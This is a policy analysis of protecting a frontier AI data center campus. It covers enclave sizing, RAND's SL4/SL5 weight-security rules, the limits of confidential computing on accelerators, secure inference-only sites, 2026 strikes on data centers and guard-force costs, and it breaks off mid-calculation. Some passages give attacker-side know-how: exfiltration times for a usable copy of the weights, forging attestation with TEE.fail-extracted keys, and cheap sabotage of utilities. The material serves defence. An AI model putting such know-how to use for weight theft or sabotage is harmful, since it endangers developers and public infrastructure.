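The answer depends on what the company does with the model. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and takes up two terabytes, and the site is the reference campus, which has 7,000 racks.

The smallest useful enclave holds only stored copies and encryption keys. A training checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it also contains a more precise copy of the weights and running averages that the training software needs. In a common setup this comes to 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes:

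- 1,000 checkpoints × 14 terabytes × 3 copies = 42 petabytes
- 42 petabytes ÷ 5 petabytes per storage rack ≈ 9 racks

Three more racks for the key servers bring the enclave to 12 racks, or 0.2% of the campus. This works for a backup vault, but on a working campus the key servers have to release a key whenever a machine outside the enclave runs the model, and that machine then holds the decrypted weights.

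An enclave for running the model can still be fairly small. One copy needs about ten accelerators, so a rack of 72 can hold seven copies. If the company reserves 10,000 accelerators for its most capable model, perhaps for its own researchers and a few government customers, it needs 139 racks, or 2% of the campus. A popular public service might need ten times as many racks.

A training run uses as many accelerators as the company can give it. The 14 terabytes of training data about the model would barely fit in the memory of one rack, but one rack would take far too long to train a frontier model. The software therefore spreads thousands of copies of the model across the site, each working on different data, and regularly combines the results. A run on 80% of the campus would put parts of the model in 5,600 racks. Any one of these racks has enough memory for a complete copy, so a thief might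 need to reach only one.

| Use of the enclave | Racks | Share of campus | Floor area (square feet) | Repair visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and keys | 12 | 0.2% | 5,000 | Very few |
| Serving cluster, 10,000 accelerators | 139 | 2% | 60,000 | 2 |
| Serving cluster, 100,000 accelerators | 1,389 | 20% | 600,000 | 20 |
| Training run on most of the site | 5,600 | 80% | 2,400,000 | 80 |

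The floor areas are calculated at the campus average of about 430 square feet per rack, and the repair visits at the middle failure rate. The sizes of the two serving clusters are assumptions.

Protecting the smaller serving cluster would be manageable. It would take up about as much floor area as twenty 3,000-square-foot SCIFs, and one pair of technicians could handle its two repairs a day. An enclave for training would cover nearly five of the six buildings, so the company would save little compared with hardening every data hall.

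Companies seem to be moving toward uses that need smaller enclaves. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that running models and continuing research appear to account for a growing share of computing, which training used to dominate. A company can also decide which models need the strictest protection and run the others elsewhere on the campus. But it has to size the enclave for the largest job it will ever run there. If a protected training run takes up five buildings for three months a year, those buildings need shielding all year. Ordinary technicians could work in them between runs, but someone would then have to search 5,600 racks for anything they left behind.

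### RAND's two ways to keep the weights

At SL4, a company can have several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND's limits apply to every connection if the setup is a single device, but only to traffic entering or leaving the building if it is a data center, including traffic to and from the developer's own offices. A large setup therefore has fewer connections to control for its size, but many more people work inside it.

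At SL5, every copy of the weights must be in one of two kinds of storage. The first is a completely isolated network. Data may leave it only rarely, after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month by any route. People carry the encrypted data out on media that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that limit is 20 gigabytes, so a DVD would be acceptable but an ordinary Blu-ray disc would be slightly too large.

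RAND expects companies to use this network for at least some of their research as well as for training. It would be poorly suited to running a public service. At four bytes of text per token, 50 gigabytes a month is about 4,800 tokens a second, enough for roughly 900 people reading continuously. If each of the 10,000 accelerators in the smaller serving cluster produced 100 tokens a second, the cluster would produce a million tokens a second. Compressing the text would not reduce it nearly enough to fit.

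RAND therefore proposes a second kind of storage, based on the hardware security module (HSM), for public services and for models the company uses internally. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and uses it on request without revealing it. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important keys in HSMs. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no function for reading the weights out.

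If such modules worked, they would solve much of the problem, because nobody, including the staff, could get at the weights. RAND considers this approach far more robust than the others in its study. But in 2024 it knew of no implementation, and no company appears to have shown one publicly since.

A secure module is much harder to build for model weights than for a key. A small device can hold and use a 32-byte key. A module for one copy of a two-terabyte model would have to enclose ten accelerators that together draw about 20 kilowatts, with openings for power, coolant and data that an attacker can't exploit. The smaller serving cluster would need 1,000 of these modules. RAND lists other unsolved questions, such as whether modules may copy weights to one another when demand rises, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a large number of the model's answers.

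RAND's standard for the enclosure also needs correcting. RAND calls for Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but this US standard for cryptographic devices has only four levels. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and that companies should ask national security agencies for advice.

Staff would load a newly trained model into modules inside the isolated network, and only those modules would be allowed to carry the weights out. Without the modules, a company that follows RAND's rules can train a model but has no approved way to offer it to the public.

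### How much data may leave?

A limit on outgoing data gives a minimum time for theft over the network:

**minimum time = usable size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate**

A usable copy of a model can be much smaller than the original file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each parameter is stored in 4 bits instead of 16, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. At 50 gigabytes a month, a thief would need 40 months to take the full two terabytes but four months to take a usable 200 gigabytes.

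For a model of this size, RAND's SL4 example is stricter than the monthly cap. It limits all network connections together to 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 100 gigabytes, or about 3 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the thief would need two years. RAND wants the hardware to enforce this limit, for example through cables that can't carry more, because an attacker who takes over a computer can change its software settings.

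Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. Both views may be right for different uses. A researcher who wants an experiment's result may need only a few kilobytes, but a public service has to send out everything its customers ask for.

The limits also make the network a bad route for theft, which gives a state more reason to try the door.

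### The enclave in the draft SL5 standard

In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the outer network around the Weight Enclaves doesn't connect to the internet or any other outside network. It can link offices and data centers in different cities, but only through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

The enclaves have stricter rules. Engineers can't write and try out code there, and they have to test and cryptographically sign every program before it runs there. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and people have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

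This design is mainly for a company whose AI models do much of its research. A protected model in the enclave might propose an experiment, which then runs on a confined machine in the outer network. To reduce the outgoing data, Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending only the model's answer without its reasoning, combining results before sending them, or having the protected model write a short plan for a less capable model outside to carry out.

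The draft does not give a figure for the bandwidth limit, because the right figure depends on the size of the model. The approach also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, so companies will need other controls if small models become dangerous enough to protect.

The outer network has no systems that the public can reach, so the design doesn't provide for a public chatbot that uses a protected model. A company that wanted to sell access to its best model would have to keep another copy elsewhere, and a state would presumably target that copy.

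Red Zones can be large even when the enclave is small, because the outer network has to be in one too. Suppose the company has a 139-rack enclave and uses another 2,000 racks for experiments on the outer network. The enclave takes up 2% of the campus, but the Red Zones take up 31%. If the company cared only about theft of the weights, it could reasonably apply lighter rules to those 2,000 racks.

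The draft requires each enclave to be in a single physical facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. It doesn't specify whether a campus with six buildings counts as one facility, but its rule on protected conduit between buildings suggests that an enclave may span more than one building.

If the five buildings exchanged a two-terabyte update every ten seconds during training, each would send about 17 petabytes a day, which is too much to carry on drives. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates on drives once a day. That would reduce the number of daily exchanges from more than 8,000 to one, and it might not work for most kinds of training.

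For the 139-rack cluster, the task force's open question of whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building makes a big difference:

- **Racks.** The enclave could share a hall with other machines, in locked and shielded racks. This would use the least space, but technicians repairing neighboring machines would work within arm's reach of it.
- **A room.** The company would wall off about 60,000 square feet. Other technicians would stay outside, though pipes and cables might still pass through from the rest of the building.
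- **A building.** The cluster would fill only 12% of an average building on the campus. The company would have to harden eight times as much space as it needed, or put up a smaller building for the purpose.

The best choice is probably a separate room in an existing hall, or a small separate building in a new design. The question hardly matters for a training run that uses most of the site, since the run fills nearly five buildings.

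### Could the chips protect the weights?

The strictly guarded area could shrink even for training if accelerators kept the weights secret from a person with the hardware in hand. Confidential computing goes part of the way by isolating the model in a protected part of the machine. A session works roughly like this:

1. The owner stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
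2. The machine that will run the model starts in a protected mode. Its processor and accelerators produce signed reports of what they are and how they are configured, a step called attestation.
3. The key server checks the reports. As Nvidia describes for its own system, it releases the key only if the machine is running the expected software.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and runs the model.
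5. The hardware encrypts data that has to travel over exposed links between chips.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this protection covers the main processor's memory, the accelerator's memory, the link between them and the links between accelerators on the chip generation that includes the GB300. Protecting the links between accelerators is important progress because a frontier model doesn't fit on one chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) could use only one accelerator at a time with this protection enabled on their server with the older H100.

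The processor encrypts its memory, but Gu and colleagues explain that code and data ultimately have to be unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. The accelerator instead relies on blocking the rest of the machine from accessing that memory. This works against a hacker who controls the server's software. Against someone with laboratory equipment, the protection depends on how hard the chip is to open.

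Nvidia assumes a fairly capable attacker, who may control the server, read or alter the traffic between processor and accelerator, and even remove the accelerator. But it excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to reach the memory inside. Gu and colleagues note that these attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That would stop most criminals, but a state with a thousand people and a billion dollars can buy hundreds of the same chips to practice on.

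An attacker may not even need to open the accelerator. Current Nvidia accelerators depend on the main processor's protected mode, so defeating that mode effectively undermines the accelerator's protection too. In October 2025, US researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected modes of recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker can use such keys to fake the attestation that a server with Nvidia accelerators relies on. The attack requires physical access, which Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to withstand.

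This weakness follows from a choice manufacturers made. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, finds that they have favored hardware that slows computing very little, even if it resists physical attack less well. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. Research designs often make the same assumption. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about a model and how someone is running it, excludes physical attacks from the threats it addresses.

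For now, confidential computing can supplement guards but cannot replace them. RAND listed it as an SL4 measure in 2024, on the condition that the hardware resist physical attack, and noted that the versions in accelerators did not. That condition is still unmet. Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, calls the technology promising as one part of a system for securing weights, which seems right.

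The distinction is easy to miss in product descriptions. In a reference design for running models on a customer's own site, Nvidia writes that the model's developer "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". This may be true if the customer is a bank that wants to use the model, but a hostile state that controls the site can try the attacks that Nvidia excludes.

Outsiders also have trouble checking how well the protection works. Nvidia leaves many details unpublished and most of the relevant software is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together the design from patents, public documents and their own measurements. They reported the security problems they found to Nvidia.

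### What better chips would change

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that control access to their own memory without relying on the main processor, and that detect tampering and can erase their data in response. The protection would have to cover the computing circuits and memory as well as the small component that stores the keys. The accelerators would also run only signed code, and the company would have to ensure that nobody could combine harmless-looking operations to extract the weights.

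Researchers have built parts of this. With Ascend-CC, a 2024 design that Thiergart and colleagues cite, the owner does not have to trust the machine's main processor. *Tessera* (2026) describes how smaller chips, such as those in phones, can keep weights encrypted in external memory and decrypt them only inside the chip, so someone who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

This would be harder to do in a data center accelerator because of the speed required. A GB300 would have to decrypt 8 terabytes a second to keep up with its memory, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, about 22. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that companies have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

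Even a good tamper-resistant chip would probably only delay a state, but delay helps a lot when guards are nearby. An accelerator loses the weights soon after the power goes off, so a thief can't simply take the chip to a laboratory and has to attack it while it is running. If that takes hours, cameras and a guard force that arrives in five minutes should be enough to stop it. The company might then be able to use ordinary guards and vet fewer technicians in its training halls, and keep the strictest rules for the 12 racks with stored copies and keys.

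Chips that leave the site for repair remain a risk. Each Nvidia accelerator has a permanent identity key, which it uses to prove it is genuine. If a state extracted this key from a discarded chip, it might be able to pass off its own machine as a trusted one. The key server should therefore reject any chip that has left the building. The company would still need protection against eavesdropping on the chips' electromagnetic signals.

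### A data center only for running models

A company that doesn't want to wait for better chips can change the data center instead. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes small sites that only run trained models, with SL5 protection against the most advanced states. RAND believes companies or governments could build them today with proven technology.

The design divides the site's systems into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, links whose hardware carries data in only one direction. In a simple version, questions would enter through one diode and answers would leave through another. An attacker who got a malicious question in could not send data both ways over either link. But a diode controls only the direction of the data, so the weights could still leave through the outgoing link if nothing limited the volume or checked the contents.

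RAND also wants designers to leave out every feature the site doesn't need and to use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts behave as specified. This is much easier with a simple circuit that forwards text than with a general-purpose server running millions of lines of code.

The site is awkward to use because connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people may enter. Fixed software stops an attacker from getting in through a routine update, but it also stops engineers from quickly fixing a bug or adding a feature. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they won't suit most other uses. A consumer chatbot, for example, changes too often, and researchers need to change the code they run.

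Comer and Young made similar choices in the concept they presented in March. Their site has no networking, restricts what people may bring in, and runs its service only intermittently. Comer works at RAND, but the two designs may differ in detail. An intermittent service would suit an analyst who can wait for a long report much better than an emergency team that needs an answer within minutes. Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", which is a good argument against converting a busy commercial hall.

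Minimal staffing looks realistic for a site of this kind. A 139-rack site would draw about 20 megawatts and have about two faults a day that needed a technician. If technicians came only once every three months, about 2% of the accelerators would be out of service by the next visit, or 7% if each fault disabled a tray of four. The software could regroup the working accelerators into complete copies of the model, so the operator could keep the hall locked for most of the year and still have more than 90% of its computing capacity.

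RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes now. Its proposal fits Nevo's plan to begin with pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Training would still need protection under both proposals, because if a company trains the model on an ordinary campus, a state can steal the weights there before anyone loads them into the secure site.

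## What is left exposed if only an enclave is protected?

Even a perfectly secured enclave would shut down if the campus lost power. The 139 racks of the smaller serving cluster would draw about 20 megawatts from the same substations as the rest of the site and use the same cooling plant.

### The case for hardening the whole campus

Power and cooling are the best reason to protect the whole site. A failure in a shared substation or cooling loop can idle thousands of racks, while a broken accelerator tray takes only four chips out of service. At the $3.1 million per GB200 rack that Patel and Nishball reported, the reference campus's racks alone would cost about $22 billion, and they could not run without outdoor equipment that costs far less.

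Unfinished halls are exposed too. A hall that is empty this year may hold the enclave next year, and anything hidden in its walls or ducts would then be inside the strictest zone. A saboteur may also want to delay the new building. In October 2026 Ukraine struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

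A major failure outside the enclave can also weaken the enclave itself. Repair crews, spare parts and suppliers' engineers all arrive in a hurry, and every hour spent checking them costs the company money, so it may rush the checks.

Starting with an enclave and protecting the rest of the campus later is hard. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and sometimes the only way. It also expects private firms to spend too little on security, because a breach harms their competitors and the country too. A company that counts only its own losses might stop at the enclave when the government would want more.

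However, protecting the whole campus can also leave its power supply exposed, because sites like Colossus 2 and Hyperion depend on power plants outside the fence. A company could post armed guards around all 500 acres of the reference campus and still lose power because of damage elsewhere.

### Hours or years

A short outage does little harm because training restarts from the last checkpoint, and six lost hours are only 0.3% of a 90-day run. The damage depends mostly on how long it takes to replace the broken equipment. The times in this table are rough estimates for a site in the United States, except for the wait for a new large transformer.

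| Failure | Time to restore | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power lost, equipment undamaged | Minutes to days | Batteries and on-site generators |
| Fiber cable cut | Hours to days | A second cable on another route |
| Pump, fan or small breaker | Hours to days | Spares on site |
| Chillers, switchgear or generators, no spares | Months to over a year | Standard models, rented units |
| Large transformer, spare available | Weeks | A spare stored away from the original |
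| Large transformer, no spare | 80 to 210 weeks | A loan from a utility |

Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tons, and factories build them to order. In 2024, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported lead times of 80 to 210 weeks. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a partly redacted study for the consultancy Gladstone AI, write that many critical data center components are on "multi-year back-order". They expect waits for Chinese-made transformers and generators to grow if China decides to keep more of them for its own data centers.

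The US government is trying to increase supply. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance domestic production. They cover grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure, according to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026). New factories will probably take years to shorten the queue.

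A spare transformer costs little compared with the racks that would sit idle without one. If six large transformers supply the reference campus and one fails, the site loses the use of about 1,170 racks, worth $3.6 billion, until the transformer is replaced. Even if a spare cost $10 million, that would be less than 0.3% of the value of the idle racks.

### Recorded attacks

Physical attacks on data centers used to be rare. Mission Critical's *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space* counts only five reported cases of sabotage or equipment theft between 2006 and 2016.

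The US grid has more experience of sabotage. In IT Brew's *Former CISA chief of staff warns that data centers face physical threats* (2025), Kiersten Todt, who held that post at the US cybersecurity agency, mentioned attacks in North Carolina. In the best-known case there, in December 2022, attackers damaged two substations in Moore County, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days. In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power and finished the repairs in 27 days. Neither utility had to wait years for new transformers, though a state might do more lasting damage.

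In 2026, data centers became military targets. Iranian drones struck three of Amazon Web Services' (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) facilities during the war between Iran and the United States. In October, Ukraine struck five Russian data centers soon after Russia struck data centers in Ukraine (ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, 2026).

| Date | Target | Reported effects | Recovery |
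|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | AWS, two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain | Structural damage, lost power, water damage from fire suppression | Some data still unrecoverable after six months |
| October 8, 9 and 11 | Yandex, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Lasting disruption to cloud, payment, map and AI services | Months or years, most experts predict |
| October 14 | Sberbank, at Balakovo | Damage not disclosed | No date given |
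| October 18 | VKontakte, in St. Petersburg | Damage not disclosed | No date given |

AWS announced on September 15 that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS gave no date for recovery. Most customers had resumed work by then by restoring backups or copying surviving data to other regions.

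Yandex may have trouble replacing its chips as well as its buildings. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Yandex's three supercomputers, all in the data centers that Ukraine struck, use American-designed chips that Russia can't easily buy. An American company wouldn't face export controls, but it would have to compete with other AI developers for chips.

Damage to a given area could also destroy far more computing at the reference campus than at the Kaluga site, because the reference campus would use about seven times as much power per square foot. The Kaluga site draws 63 megawatts and covers 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

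These strikes are good evidence that a military attack can disable a data center for months. They are much weaker evidence about covert sabotage in peacetime, because they all happened during open wars and outside the United States.

### What the warnings are based on

Harris and Harris warned before these strikes that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of service for more than six months. They interviewed over 100 specialists and visited a data center in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence personnel. The estimate rests on two conversations. A special forces operator judged that a strike on one key component would cost less than $20,000, and the site's security lead, asked how long recovery would take, said, "A year? Six months at least."

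The security lead presumably knew the site well, but this was a spoken estimate about a single facility, and outsiders can't check the redacted details. AWS's experience makes the recovery time more believable. Harris and Harris also report that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack, so a company should fix such weak points before paying to guard the whole site.

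*Securing the Stack* (2026), by the Washington think tank American Security Project, makes a broader argument with less original evidence. It calls for at least $500 billion in extra computing investment and $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030. Its source for the first figure is an article by the consultancy Bain on demand for computing, and its source for the second is a property adviser's guide to data center costs. Neither is a study of attacks. It also cites a survey in which 61% of industry professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024, but the survey measures concern rather than incidents. The report mentions attacks with homemade explosives on data centers' outdoor equipment without giving dates, places or damage.

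In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Rajic also urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings that house the internet.

### Would a rival state do it?

Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to "steeply increase" as rivals draw level, and thinks the victim might never catch up. She says nobody knows how long an interruption a company could survive.

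A simple calculation supports part of her argument. If research advances in proportion to computing, then:

**progress lost ≈ share of computing lost × length of the outage**

A company with all its computing on one campus would lose six months of progress in a six-month outage. If the campus were one of four equal sites, the company would lose a month and a half. A company with a year's lead could stay ahead after either loss, but one with a month's lead would fall behind either way. The same attack therefore helps a close rival more than a distant one. If research is speeding itself up, the loss could be larger.

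The company can reduce the loss by moving its most important work to other sites and pausing something less urgent there. Training is easier to move than a service that must answer users quickly, because it depends much less on location, according to Brookings. But a company without other sites would struggle to rent replacements, since only 1% of data center space is available, according to the American Security Project.

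Rules against theft also make it harder to move a training run to another site. A checkpoint for the trillion-parameter model is 14 terabytes, and sending it at RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month would take more than 23 years. The SL5 draft is more practical, since it lets people carry large transfers on encrypted drives. The company would have to prepare a second protected site in advance and keep sending it recent checkpoints. That would save the training run if the first campus failed, but it would also give thieves a second site to target.

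Deterrence works better against open attacks than hidden ones. A foreign state that bombed a campus in Texas would risk war with the United States, and its own data centers could be attacked in return. The countries involved in the 2026 strikes were already fighting, so those strikes don't show that deterrence fails in peacetime. Deterrence could still weaken if a state believed that falling behind in AI would be worse than retaliation.

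A state can avoid retaliation if its sabotage looks like an ordinary breakdown. Harris and Harris therefore want security good enough that the United States can tell who attacked. For a campus, this means keeping camera footage and access logs, limiting who works on the utilities, and saving failed parts for investigators. Even when these measures don't prevent the damage, they make it harder for the attacker to deny responsibility.

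### What a fence can't stop

Fences and guards do little against a drone or missile. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, anti-drone jamming and air defense as possible protection, but warns that they are costly and may not reliably stop repeated drone swarms or attacks on the power supply. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Underground data centers would still need power and a way to remove heat.

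A private company can't build its own air defense either. Federal law has generally barred private companies from jamming or shooting down drones, and only the military operates missile defenses. The military has other places to protect. ABC News reports that the war with Iran drained stockpiles of Patriot interceptors, and quotes an analyst saying Russia doesn't have enough air defense for such a big country.

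Some former officials, industry insiders and lawyers suggest bringing data center security closer to that of nuclear plants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. Nuclear plants have armed guards and strict access controls, but federal rules don't require their operators to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States. Defending against those attacks is the government's job, and it would make little sense to expect more of an AI company than of a nuclear plant operator.

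Against a military attack, computing capacity at other sites is probably a better investment than a stronger perimeter. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that cheap drones are turning concentrated infrastructure from a cost advantage into a security risk. A company could build four 250-megawatt campuses in different regions instead of one gigawatt campus, so that losing one would reduce its capacity by a quarter.

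Splitting a 500-acre campus into four 125-acre sites doubles the total length of fence, if all the sites are square, and may require four enclaves. A training run that needs most of the gigawatt would also have to exchange enormous amounts of data between regions. Splitting the campus therefore suits a company that mainly runs finished models better than one that wants to train the largest model possible.

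The backup also has to be far enough away. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers meant to keep a local failure from spreading. In Bahrain, the damage reached several zones, more than this arrangement could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers and then lost three in four days.

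Plans for accidents tend to assume that failures are independent. If each of six sites had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of exactly three failing together would be about one in 50,000. This calculation doesn't apply when an enemy chooses the targets, because the enemy can attack several sites at once. Ukraine fared better than Russia partly because it kept copies of critical data in allied European countries, whereas Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia.

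### A graded layout

Between protecting only an enclave and hardening everything, a company could divide the campus into three grades of security.

An ordinary perimeter would surround the whole site, with the fence, gates, cameras and guards that a good commercial operator already has. It would keep out trespassers and small groups, and give guards time to respond. Construction crews and most staff would need only ordinary checks.

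**Hardened utilities** would include the substations, cooling plant, generators, fiber entry points and their control rooms. A small vetted crew would maintain them, and visiting technicians would have escorts. The company would put physical barriers around the parts that take longest to replace, keep the utilities' control systems off outside networks, and divide the plant so that one failure can't stop every hall. It would store spare transformers and other slow-to-replace equipment elsewhere. These areas wouldn't need radio shielding or soundproofing, because they hold no model weights.

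**A state-level core** would give the weights and keys full SL5 protection. Its backup power and cooling should be separate from the rest of the campus, which is realistic for a 20-megawatt serving cluster. If the core had to hold a training run that used most of the site, the company would save money mainly on the land and utilities.

Halls under construction would start in the ordinary zone. Any hall that might later join the core would leave that zone when a vetted crew took over to fit it out.

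| Attacker's aim | Most useful protection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | Core | Good, if every copy stays inside it |
| Steal training methods | Controls on code and offices | Poor, because many methods are outside the campus |
| Secretly corrupt a training run | Core and checks on the results | Fair, but software attacks remain |
| Disable power or cooling on site | Hardened utilities and spares | Fair, with weeks offline instead of months |
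| Cut off power or fiber beyond the fence | On-site generation and second routes | Depends on utilities and telecom companies |
| Destroy the campus in a war | Other sites and public air defense | Poor for the campus, better for the company |

After the core, hardening the utilities would give the company the most protection for its money. A few vetted crews and well-chosen spares could prevent the longest outages. Extending SL5 rules to every pump house would not stop a drone attack, and it would subject many more people to those rules.

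Protecting only an enclave leaves the utilities outside the fence exposed. The American Security Project says Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, kept access to US energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. In 2024, CISA assessed that the group aimed to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. Better guards at an AI campus can't protect the utility's computers, so the site needs enough power and cooling of its own to shut down safely or keep the core running.

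### Are AI data centers critical infrastructure?

Because most of these outside systems belong to someone else, some groups want the US government to take a larger role. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2024 presidential memorandum recognizes 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency. AI data centers don't have their own sector and fall under several of the 16.

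The American Security Project wants to make AI data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. The sector would include only projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, the threshold in a 2025 executive order on data center permits. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a wider AI sector that would also include model developers, chipmakers and the companies that deliver AI services.

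ARI applies four tests that CISA has proposed for new sectors:

- Its parts provide common functions.
- Disrupting it would be debilitating.
- Existing rules don't manage the risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

An AI campus may not meet the disruption test. Shutting down a campus that only trains next year's model might not affect anyone outside the company for months, while losing one that runs services for hospitals and government agencies could resemble the disruption in Russia. American Security Project cites a survey in which 60% of critical infrastructure operators had adopted AI, but this doesn't show that they would stop working without it. The case for designation is therefore stronger for sites that provide essential services than for large data centers in general.

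Designation would not by itself pay for guards or bring air defenses to a campus. ARI separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, which suggests it doesn't expect designation to be enough. Designation could also add paperwork, and American Security Project itself complains that overlapping rules already slow construction.

The clearest benefit would be better information. American Security Project says that operators rarely report physical intrusions because nobody requires them to, and IAPS says that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023. IAPS wants the government to include relevant AI data centers in its forthcoming rules on reporting cyber incidents, or to set up voluntary sharing and require reports through federal contracts. Voluntary sharing and contract requirements don't depend on creating a new sector. Reports of unexplained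 equipment failures would be especially useful, because the government could spot the same fault at five campuses when each company may see only its own broken chiller.

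## What would it cost?

The closest thing to a published price for SL5 at a large AI site is Nevo's estimate, in the proposal for government-owned SL5 sites, that full-scale construction would require "tens of billions in funding". Nevo gives no calculation and doesn't separate the cost of security from that of chips, power and buildings. A gigawatt campus costs tens of billions of dollars without any special security, so the estimate is little help in working out what SL5 would add.

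Other published figures are less directly relevant. American Security Project wants $2 billion for defenses by 2030, but that covers the whole country and includes cybersecurity. Harris and Harris quote a cyber operative who called SL5 "a mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. Another of their experts thought that even SL4 would need a "massive investment" and at least a year and a half. Guidepost Solutions' *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* reports John Bekisz's estimate that advanced security costs up to 5% of construction. Guidepost sells security advice, and Bekisz had drones and regional conflict in mind, which call for different measures from a radio-shielded hall.

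The totals below are rough estimates based on what governments pay for guards and secure buildings. None comes from a published study, and some of the assumptions behind them are little better than guesses.

### What a gigawatt costs anyway

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center owned by a large US cloud company costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Epoch includes servers, buildings, electricity, maintenance, staff, land and taxes, and assumes that all the power comes from the grid.

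To compare a building with a guard's salary, the model turns upfront costs into yearly ones:

**annual cost = upfront cost × capital recovery factor**

The factor depends on how long the asset lasts and what the owner pays for capital. A 15-year life and a 10% cost of capital, for example, give about 0.13. Epoch AI uses 0.13 for buildings and 0.24 for servers and network equipment, which wear out sooner. At those rates, $1 billion of walls costs $130 million a year, and $1 billion of servers costs $240 million.

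Most of the money goes to the machines. At the $3.1 million per rack that Patel and Nishball reported, the 7,000 racks of the reference campus would cost about $5.2 billion a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts US construction at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, so the buildings would cost about $10 billion, or $1.3 billion a year. Electricity would cost roughly $600 million a year under Epoch AI's assumptions.

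The total depends heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI's estimate is about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The price of security can be compared with this $6 billion range, which a company planning a campus already has to accept.

### Guards

Staffing a guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. An officer who works 220 eight-hour shifts a year covers 1,760 of those hours, so each post needs about five officers.

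The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, is the best source for what an armed officer costs. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit Report* lists 2,319 authorized positions at the weapons sites in 2003 and a projected guard force cost of more than $251 million that year, or about $108,000 per officer. US consumer prices have since risen by roughly 80%, which would make it about $195,000 today, so $200,000 is a reasonable round number.

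A company that hires guards in a hurry may pay more. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the number of authorized positions at the weapons sites rose by 17%, while the annual cost was due to rise by 67%. Overtime probably explains part of the difference, because GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) reports that the guards worked a lot of it for an extended period.

How many posts would the reference campus need? One plausible layout has 50:

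- 6 at the three vehicle gates
- 15 at the building doors in regular use
- 18 in response teams of three, one team for each of the six buildings
- 6 on patrol
- 5 in control rooms and in command

That comes to 250 officers:

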